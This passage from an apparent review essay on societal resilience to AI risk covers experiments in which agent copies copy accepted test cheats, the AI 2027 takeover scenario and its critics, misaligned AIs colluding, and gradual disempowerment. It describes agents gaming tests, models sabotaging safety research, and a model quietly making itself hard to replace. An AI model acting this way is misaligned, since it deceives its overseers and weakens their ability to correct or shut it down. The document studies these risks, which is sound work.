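| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The reviewer in the third row was another copy of the same model, and it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it read. This supports using AI to check AI, at least when the fault is fairly easy to see. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and about a third of the agents that saw it then cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop others from copying it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would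 stop the spread, and deletion seems the obvious precaution for companies to try.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Nobody marked any of this work as accepted. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Among the other agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

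Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after reading a warning about a cheat with no label, but 82% did so if the record showed that the system had accepted it. It is less clear whether agents kept cheating on new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. In the networks, however, all 3,055 agents that received a second problem followed the rule.

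These results show that copies can fail together in a way that tests of a single copy would miss. Suppose a company gives the same problem to three agents and compares their answers. If each cheats 7% of the time, independently, all three will cheat about 0.03% of the time. If all three have seen an accepted cheat and each then cheats 94% of the time, all three will cheat about 83% of the time. The shared record is then a common cause of failure, like the one in the formula for layers of defence. The model's weights and the rule against cheating are the same in both cases.

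The experiments in this study show that copies of a model can fail together without conspiring. The agents had no hidden plan and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show that copies of a deceptive model would conspire. Different companies' agents don't normally share a team record, but they may draw on the same public code, and Vaid warns that any shared store of work can spread a violation from one agent to many. Nobody yet knows whether training a later model on accepted cheats would make it lastingly worse.

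### Work with results nobody can check in time

Audits are much easier when something outside the model shows whether its work was good. Tasks differ greatly in this respect.

| Work | Independent check | When people know |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and payments | Bank statements, complaints from suppliers | Days or weeks |
| Code with tests | Tests that the model hasn't seen | Minutes, but only for faults the tests cover |
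| Legal filings | Opposing lawyers and the court | Months, and good lawyers may still disagree |
| Strategic advice | How the decision turned out | Years, or never |
| AI safety research | Whether later models behave as predicted | Perhaps too late |

Outside defences can catch sabotage in the first row even if nobody understands the model. If an AI bookkeeper diverts a payment, the bank's records will not match the company's, and the supplier will ask for its money. Sabotage in code is harder to catch because tests can confirm that a program does what it should, but they rarely show that it does nothing else. Vaid's experiments also show that agents can pass a visible test without doing the work properly, and the study's recommendations include accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Those tests should not come from another copy of the model that wrote the code.

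In the lower rows, the delay alone can make an audit too late to be useful. If 1,000 organisations each act on one major recommendation a month and the results take two years to appear, they will have acted on about 24,000 before they can judge the first. Even then, a bad result is weak evidence that the model gave bad advice. Suppose half of company mergers fail anyway, and a model's advice raises this to 55%. An investigator who looked only at outcomes would need about 780 mergers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No single company makes that many, and by the time an industry had, most of the damage would be irreversible.

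Kapoor and Narayanan note that sorting legal requests by subject is easy to evaluate because it has clear right answers, but that preparing legal filings is not easy to evaluate, and automating it would change the profession most. They use this difference to argue that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness. The same difference also limits their argument about trust, because a model can have an excellent record on work that people can check and then be used for work that they can't.

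In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests of open-ended AI research. For now this offers some protection, since people are less likely to rely on work that experts can see is poor. But it also makes sabotage harder to recognise, because when a model known to be weak at strategy gives bad advice, its users will blame the weakness. As models improve, experts will find it harder to judge their work, and organisations will have more reason to act on it. Sabotage of safety research, in which a misaligned model could weaken the defences people were building against it, is central to the AI 2027 scenario.

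### What a second supplier adds

When thousands of organisations depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many machines ran the same software. They accept that an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and they treat the concentration of power as the underlying problem. Their defence therefore relies on a variety of suppliers that the market may not provide.

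The most important services may have the least choice of AI model. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, transport and communications, while investment in it is concentrated in a handful of companies. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They want safeguards in place now, because replacing a model will be harder and more expensive once a utility has built its operations around it.

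Dividing customers between two suppliers makes it less likely that every organisation is harmed at once, but it doesn't reduce the average number harmed. Suppose each supplier's model has an independent 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If 1,000 organisations all use one supplier, there is a 2% chance that all of them have a dangerous model. If half of them use the other supplier instead, the chance that at least one group has a dangerous model rises to about 4%, but the chance that both do falls to 0.04%. The expected number of affected organisations is 20 either way. The split is still worthwhile because an unaffected half can keep essential services running and help the others recover.

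A single organisation can gain more by having the second model check the first. Suppose the first model produces a million outputs and sabotages 100 of them. The second model does the same tasks, and people examine every case in which the two disagree. If the models disagree 3% of the time for reasons other than sabotage, and the second model's answers expose 80 of the 100 sabotaged outputs, people will have about 30,000 cases to examine. That is a lot of work, but a random sample of the same size would contain only about three sabotaged outputs. This method works well for payments and calculations but less well for strategic advice, because two good advisers often disagree.

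The second supplier has to be unrelated to the first. Two products with different names may run the same underlying model, and one company may have trained its model on another's outputs. Even a separate developer may not help, since Jha found that mixing developers made no measurable difference to how well a panel of monitors found planted flaws. A second supplier helps most when the cause of the failure is specific to one company, such as OpenAI's new training signal in 2025, and least when the work is hard to check.

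Vaid's study is more encouraging. All five OpenAI models became more likely to cheat when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team with models from both developers would therefore have included some agents that reported the problem. But this result comes from only one Anthropic model on one kind of task, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A buyer can't assume that one developer's models will always be the honest ones.

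Governments could encourage diversity by promoting competition and the open release of models. Kapoor and Narayanan cautiously favour both, but acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They therefore want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as the pair expect.

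## The dispute over the AI 2027 takeover scenario

A deceptive model could use the trust it earns in everyday work to gain far more control than its tasks require. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which this leads to human extinction. They intended it as a prediction, not a recommendation, and made it as concrete as they could, although they knew that many details would turn out wrong. The detail helps in studying resilience because critics can point to the step at which they think an outside defence would hold.

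### The Race ending

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. During 2027, AI systems take over OpenBrain's programming and then its research, so each generation helps build the next one faster. By September the company's best model, Agent-4, has long-term aims that conflict with the company's. Researchers notice signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

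In an alternative ending, the committee slows down and OpenBrain builds a safer model. In the "Race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Agent-5's advice is so good that officials keep giving it more authority, so it doesn't need a coup. The table shows how its control grows and which outside defence would have to work at each step.

| Date | What happens | Defence that would have to work |
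|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee keeps using Agent-4 | Government oversight |
| Early 2028 | Most senior American officials rely on Agent-5 | Advice from an independent source |
| 2028 | Agent-5 directs the building of robot factories and weapons | Limits on what AI systems may control |
| 2029 | The US and China replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of both misaligned AIs | Independent inspection of the successor |
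| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, mostly with biological weapons | Biological, cyber and physical defences |

Agent-4 never tries to escape, so the payment controls and takedowns that work against escaped copies would not apply. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains why it stays in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies own most of the suitable processors, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the models still running at those companies, and someone might notice it. A model that stays can use the company's computers and, once officials depend on its advice, their authority as well.

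Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular aims that Agent-4 develops. The assumption that it would be misaligned at all mostly reflected the team's existing beliefs, and he calls himself generally confused about how likely alignment is to succeed. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that a model like Agent-4 will exist, and is more useful for asking what could stop such a model if it did.

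### What the authors have changed

The year in the title was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median dates were later. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

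The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

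Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

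These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they don't settle whether a misaligned AI could defeat everyone else. But they do affect estimates of how much time people will have to prepare, which matters a great deal to the scenario's best-known critic.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his case gets stronger the longer it takes. He objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet a year later people have little new protection against disease. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and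 air filters.

Buterin thinks cleaner indoor air, fast warnings of infection and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. His illustrative figures for the three are 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18. These are rough guesses about disease in general, and a weapon designed to get around the defences might spread more easily. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But his argument requires only a high chance that an attack would partly fail, which might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

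Buterin says such defences can protect more than a few enthusiasts only if three things are true. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all three would hold about half the time. Buterin thinks the first is uncertain and depends on whether governments buy all their security from one supplier. He thinks pessimists dismiss the other two too quickly, and he argues for both.

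On hacking, he expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had such tools, developers would find the flaws before releasing their software. He also argues that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

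This argument is persuasive about what is technically possible but less so about 2030, because in the Race ending the AI copies that could write the secure code belong to the attacker. His trend line for falling bug rates is also weak evidence, since it comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes that programmers use the best available techniques.

Persuasion is the hardest of the three to defend against. Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader has an adviser that is only slightly less capable. He cites a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and scans messages for scams and rumours. He admits that giving everyone such an assistant in time would be very difficult, but thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important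 decisions.

He therefore favours several policies that many people who fear AI takeover also support: slowing the development of superintelligence, continuing alignment research and making AI companies more transparent. Unlike some of them, he opposes a race to build one dominant, well-meaning AI, because nobody could counter it if it turned out to be misaligned.

### Who would build the defences?

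Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and agreed with much of it. He accepted that extinction would probably be messier than in the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple and short. He also agreed that a longer wait for superhuman AI would leave more time to build defences.

Kokotajlo disagrees most with Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. He points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but the strongest ones at any given time must not be misaligned.

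The commenter abramdemski raised probably the most serious objection to Buterin's argument. In the Race ending, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and those AIs would have to develop the defensive technology. If a device would block the takeover, they could fail to invent it or supply a version that worked badly. More AI companies might not help, because they would all train models by similar methods on similar data. This common cause of failure would defeat biological, cyber and persuasion defences together, although they look like separate layers.

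Abramdemski also argued that showing one method of killing people would fail achieves little, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any that critics had considered. This is a fair reason not to feel safe after blocking biological weapons. But it does not make every defence worthless, because safeguards based on physical limits could obstruct even an unforeseen plan.

Kokotajlo made the same objection to the loyal adviser. In the Race ending, no rival company has a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent's AI is capable, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese adviser anyway.

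Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by AI. If defences naturally kept ahead of dangers, he argued, such an AI should have existed before the problem did. The example shows that a defence can be technically possible and still arrive late because nobody had a strong enough reason to build it. But one case doesn't prove that defences generally lag, and Project Glasswing has since given some defenders a powerful model before the public had access to it.

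### Would people notice what was missing?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubted that a misaligned AI could hold back defensive technology without being detected. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff, who presumably want to survive, could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI should have found but didn't list, that would be some evidence of sabotage. The company could then train the model not to hold back. Davidson thought it unlikely that OpenBrain would go to this much trouble, and was unsure how much it would help.

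Kokotajlo answered that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to avoid gathering too much unaccountable power, the company would quite possibly be pursuing none of them. Few people would conclude from this that OpenAI was malicious, because reasonable people disagree about which measures matter. He expects a misaligned AI to benefit from the same kind of disagreement. It could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious but could not persuade enough of the others.

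A calculation supports both of them. Suppose reviewers initially see a 10% chance that the AI is working against them, and that a saboteur is twice as likely as an honest AI to leave out any particular good idea. One omission raises their estimate to about 18%, and five independent omissions raise it to about 78%. Davidson's comparison could therefore catch an AI that withheld many good ideas, but an AI that left out one crucial idea would look much like an honest one that had overlooked it.

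Comparing lists would also miss an idea that the AI included but developed badly. People would have to build and test the device themselves to find the flaw, or use an AI that they had separate reasons to trust.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in the comparison with OpenAI. He thought that pressure from nearly all of civil society and the American government would have a substantial effect on OpenAI. OpenBrain's staff have similar power over their AI, since they can retrain it or shut it down. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted these defences. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. This part of the dispute is mainly about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to look for gaps and would act on what they found before depending on the AI for everything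 else.

### How much does a six-month lag matter?

Kokotajlo fears that Buterin's second-strongest AI, even if aligned, would lose if it were six months behind, because the leading AI could think of a strategy that the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of building an aligned system to delay a company by more than three months, so solving alignment might push it out of the leading group.

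Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it require physical construction that takes years. Judging by the scenario's numbers, each of them seems right about part of the problem. At one point, OpenBrain makes a year's normal progress in AI algorithms every week. If that pace lasted, a six-month lag would equal about 26 years of normal progress, and the defenders might not understand the attacker's inventions.

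Factories grow much more slowly. If two sides start with equal industries that double every *T* months, and one of them has a lead of *L* months, its industry is larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Doubling time of the factories | With a three-month lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times larger | 1.4 times larger |
| 6 months | 1.4 times larger | 2 times larger |
| 3 months | 2 times larger | 4 times larger |
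| 1 month | 8 times larger | 64 times larger |

In the scenario, the robot economy at first doubles in about a year or a little less. At that rate, a six-month lead means only about 40% more factories, a real but hardly decisive advantage. The authors think the doubling time might eventually fall to a few weeks, and then six months would be far too long to be behind.

The table also assumes that the defenders already have an industry. Kokotajlo cites France, which might protect its power grid and networks from superintelligent hackers but would still face an army of robots and drones from both the United States and China. He agrees with Buterin that good defences could prevent a quick and total victory, but winning the war that followed would take far more than filters and secure software.

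The race between companies has turned out closer than the scenario assumed. Lifland says that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when work on the scenario began in early 2024, and that changing the plot later would have been hard. He now considers a close race more likely. The August update estimated a gap of about four months between Chinese and American models, but suggested that the true gap is larger. A close race supports Buterin's argument, but not if the competing AIs are misaligned.

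### Would misaligned AIs work together?

Finnveden expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems do this through Consensus-1.

Davidson asked why the AIs would make a deal with one another and not with people. He argued that only one faction would need to report the rest, and that humans could use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. AIs that planned to seize power by lying and breaking the law would have less reason to trust one another. He also noted that a few people could make the AIs an offer without the consent of all humanity.

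Others in the discussion doubted that such a deal would hold. Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, or trust any tool it gave them to check its compliance. Finnveden favours offering deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a large, believable offer would work, he thinks there is less than a 50% chance that people would make one. He adds that, at some level of AI capability, people could not judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

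How much people would have to offer depends on what the AI wants. If *n* AIs would share the gains from a plot equally, and each thinks it has a probability *p* of succeeding, the plot is worth a share of *p*/*n* to each. Now suppose that people offer a share *s*, and that the AI thinks they will keep their word with probability *q*. An AI that simply wants as much as possible does better by taking the offer if

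q × s > p/n

If three AIs would split the gains from a takeover equally and the plot has a 60% chance of success, each can expect 20% of everything. If one of them thinks people are 50% likely to keep their word, they would have to offer it more than 40% of everything for a deal to be worth more than the plot.

An AI that would be almost satisfied with 1% is much easier to win over. It cares mainly about whether it gets anything, so people need only make their promise more likely to be kept than the plot is to succeed, which here means above 60%. The calculation leaves out punishment for a failed plot, and including it would help the human side. The result supports Davidson's view for AIs with modest wants and Finnveden's for AIs that want ever more resources, and nobody knows which kind training would produce.

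Lifland is less sure than Finnveden that misaligned AIs from different companies could cooperate. In 2026 he guessed that they "probably" could, depending on how similar their aims were. Society would benefit somewhat from making such cooperation difficult, for example by limiting private communication between AI systems that supervise one another. Finnveden supports such efforts but expects them to become extremely hard as AIs grow more capable.

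### A version with an aligned rival

Kokotajlo challenged both Buterin and Davidson to write an alternative scenario in which defence succeeds. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who built the protective tools, and when. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, partly meets this challenge. In it, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development at the start of 2027, and one of them, Elaris Labs, has an aligned model, Elara-3.

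The American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 obscures the results, but the President decides that it is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. He then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing to Elaris. By this time Agent-4 has allied with the misaligned Chinese AI and spread abroad, where more than a dozen governments start using it because they fear American domination.

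The two misaligned AIs give a takeover only a 10% chance of success and expect Elara-3 to pull far ahead of them soon, so they offer a deal. People would keep the Earth, Elara-3 would manage a quarter of the rest of the universe on behalf of the United States and its allies, and the misaligned AIs would take the other three-quarters.

Deterrence works here much as Buterin hoped, but partly because the attackers would grow relatively weaker by waiting. In the Race ending, by contrast, Consensus-1's advantage grows every month, so good defences might only persuade it to attack later. That delay is valuable if people use it to discover the misalignment rather than to hand over more factories.

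The story doesn't prove that an aligned rival is enough. Veld assumed slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent government than in *AI 2027*, and he describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Kokotajlo commented that the scenario's events were a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might have raced on and won, or a world war might have broken out.

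### What the outcome depends on

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree more than their argument suggests. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in exactly the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo thinks 2028 would be one of them. Both would presumably give humanity a much better chance if there were an independently controlled, aligned AI of similar strength, with the authority to act and defences already in place. Elara-3 has most of these advantages, but people still lose three-quarters of space.

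Without an aligned AI of similar strength, defenders have to rely on people, older models and physical safeguards. These might protect particular sites and make an attack slower or less complete, but they would not let defenders keep up with the attacker's inventions. If defenders asked the leading AI to develop new technology, it could deliberately build in a weakness.

An aligned AI also has to stay independent of the misaligned one. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies take over their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. A government might also merge the companies, as in Veld's version, where it happens to choose the right model. If officials had an 80% chance of choosing correctly, a merger around their choice would leave only a misaligned AI one time in five. Keeping both models running would preserve an aligned rival in those cases, but would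 leave a dangerous model running in all the others.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a single dominant AI is not the only way forward, but he would rather have countries regulate development together than rely on a balance between competing companies. Davidson takes Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose combining all American AI work into one project.

If nobody has built the defences beforehand, an aligned AI may arrive too late to help. In the Race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes about 30 months later. Defences that took three years to install would have to be started six months before superintelligence existed. Veld notes that the measures for verifying the deal in his scenario work only because people had invested in them earlier. The November forecasts make it more urgent to start with projects that don't need superhuman help, such as better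 ventilation and offline backups.

Defenders also have to protect every domain in which a single defeat would be enough for a takeover. If four such domains would each withstand an attack 99% of the time and a fifth only 60%, the attacker can choose the fifth. Adding layers of defense would help only in that domain. The attacker's advantage is smaller if it is an AI that wants to survive its victory, because it also needs working power stations and chip factories. It might have to win in several domains, or wait until it could run an economy without people.

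Legal authority is the condition that technical discussions most easily overlook. Defenders usually have to obey laws that a misaligned AI can ignore. A security company's AI can protect its customers' computers, but it can't legally break into the attacker's. A police AI could do more within its own country once there was evidence of a crime. A military AI could act abroad, but it would risk starting a war. Meanwhile, the misaligned AI could use stolen money and computers wherever it found them.

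The law gives defenders some advantages, including open access to money, staff and electricity, and help from the authorities. Governments could add to these by deciding in advance who may disconnect a data centre and on what evidence. But very broad powers would be dangerous if the defensive AI were also misaligned. During most of the Race ending, even a trustworthy police AI would have little reason to intervene, because Agent-5 mostly follows the rules while officials choose to give it more control.

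## Power gained lawfully as institutions come to depend on AI

Officials could hand over control in the same way to AI systems that have no plan to take it. This would involve no break-in, escaped copy or attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state this way, even if AI improves only in small steps. Societal resilience would have difficulty countering this because the institutions that would have to protect people are the ones that change.

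### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because economies, cultures and states have always needed their work and cooperation. That need gives these institutions a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. We tend to overlook this pressure because every society has had it.

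People are both the economy's workers and its customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. Shops sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages fall. Unless governments redistribute the profits, people then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, but AI could eventually do the new jobs as well.

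Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that limit and change faster than people learn to resist them. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since AI-written material still has to attract readers as long as people choose what they read.

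States need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. A government that depends on taxes from skilled work has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human police has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. AI could provide the revenue and do much of the policing and administration. The government would then lose little by ignoring its citizens, and better surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew.

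The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which illustrates the danger better. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but remains a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. The precedent therefore suggests a tendency that a country can resist if it prepares early.

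Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not be able to correct unhealthy ones. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on changing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Competition makes it difficult for institutions to limit their reliance on AI. A company that checks every AI decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. This pressure can begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone.

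Each of these steps is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues support them with arguments rather than measurements, and they don't show that the pressures must outweigh people's efforts to resist. They think intervention is still possible, although they know of no "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Drift or a deliberate plan

None of this requires a misaligned model. A bank that automates its lending and a ministry that automates its paperwork may both get exactly what they asked for. Aligning each model better with its user would therefore not solve the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would be downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

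A misaligned model could take the same lawful route on purpose. For example, a model that advises an electricity company could make itself hard to remove. It could give excellent advice for years and, among many sensible savings, recommend that the company close its old control room, let experienced operators retire and keep its records in a form that only the model handles well. In *AI 2027*, the AIs attack only after they have gained this kind of trust.

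An honest model told to cut costs might recommend the same things, so the advice alone would not reveal the plan. The company could protect itself by having people who don't rely on the model review any change that would make it harder to replace. Whatever the model's motive, they would only have to ask what the company could still do without it.

The two problems also make each other worse. If the company discovered the plan and installed an aligned model, it would still have no control room. If ordinary cost-cutting had already closed the control room, a misaligned model that arrived later would have much less to do to make the company depend on it.

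### Why no alarm sounds

Most of the defences discussed so far react to an event, such as an intrusion, a suspicious payment or an injury. When a model gains power lawfully, a contract gives it access, customers pay for its computing, and its developer has no incident to report. Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers would not trip either, because the systems would be working well.

Each delegation can also be reasonable by itself. If each one hands over 1% of the decisions people still make, a regulator might find nothing wrong with any of them, but people would make only about 37% of the decisions after 100 delegations and about 13% after 200. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes humanity's loss of control as a gradual accumulation of local and often rational delegations.

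People may keep formal authority that they no longer use. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly generated. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed without opening the attachments, though the slogan was reportedly added later and nobody sent it for approval. The public noticed immediately, and the company dismissed its chief executive. The public would not notice a slightly worse maintenance schedule for a power station so readily.

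The institutions that should respond may also be coming to depend on AI. A regulator may need AI to read the reports that companies write with AI, and a parliament may need AI to understand the laws it is passing. These institutions will also gradually lose the staff who remember how to work without AI and could judge whether the change was an improvement.

### How dependence raises the price of stopping

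Utilities use AI to balance electrical loads and spot anomalies in the grid, and transport systems use it to coordinate traffic, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a model's failure may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where the failure of an AI-enabled control system may cut off power and water.

They also point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. This could make recovery much harder. If a grid operator needs AI to restart the grid, and the data centre that runs the AI needs power from the grid, neither can restart without a backup. As AI displaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene or reverse course.

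Dependence on an AI system changes the decision to switch it off. Under the earlier rule for a rogue AI, a shutdown that is certain to prevent the disaster is worth ordering if the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss is greater than the harm the shutdown would do. The table uses a loss of 100, and its last column shows the effect of a less reliable shutdown.

| Cost of the shutdown | Chance of disaster that justifies it | The same, if a shutdown works only half the time |
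|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1% | above 2% |
| 10 | above 10% | above 20% |
| 40 | above 40% | above 80% |
| 60 | above 60% | never |

When the harm from switching the system off rises from 1 to 40, leaders need to be 40% sure of a disaster, rather than 1%, before they switch it off. If they put the chance of disaster at 30%, they should switch the system off in the first case and leave it on in the second. The danger is the same, but avoiding it now does much more harm. It would be very hard to become 40% sure that a model with an excellent record was about to cause a disaster.

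Evidence can also arrive too late. Suppose the cost of a shutdown starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a 10% chance of disaster is enough to justify a cost of 8 but not 16. Evidence of that chance would then justify a shutdown after three years but not after four. An investigation that took a year could correctly identify the danger but finish when no one would act on it any more.

The loss may grow too, because a system with more access can do more damage. If the loss doubled to 200 while the harm from acting rose to 40, the threshold would be 20% instead of 40%. Under this rule, leaders become less willing to act only if the harm from acting grows faster than the loss. Leaders may be more reluctant than the rule suggests, since voters would see the blackout their leaders ordered but not the disaster it prevented. In the original example, a leader who gave the future loss half its proper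 weight would need 80% confidence to act.

This arithmetic supports Pendleton and colleagues' call for early safeguards, which they base on established methods for adopting risky technology. They argue that investment in AI is currently high enough to pay for these safeguards, but that the opportunity will not last.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). This would give AI companies more help against attacks, which could spread to every industry that uses their systems. But the designation would mainly help to keep AI running, and greater reliability could encourage customers to give up their alternatives unless the government also required them to prepare to work without AI.

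### Absorbing a partial loss of control

Society does not have to control every system all the time. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A delivery company that loses a truck can still deliver the goods by sending another, but not if an earthquake stops most of its drivers.

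Their best example is the *Titanic*. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. The passengers cared more about their lives than about the ship, and enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation could have saved them even after the crew lost control of the compartments and then of the ship.

For AI, this means designing institutions so that a failure in one doesn't spread to others, and so that people can still meet their more important goals if it does. A hospital that loses its AI scheduling system, for example, might still be able to treat emergencies. But institutions have to be independent enough not to fail together. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025. If most hospitals, banks and ministries rely on these three, a single failure could disrupt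 many of them at once.

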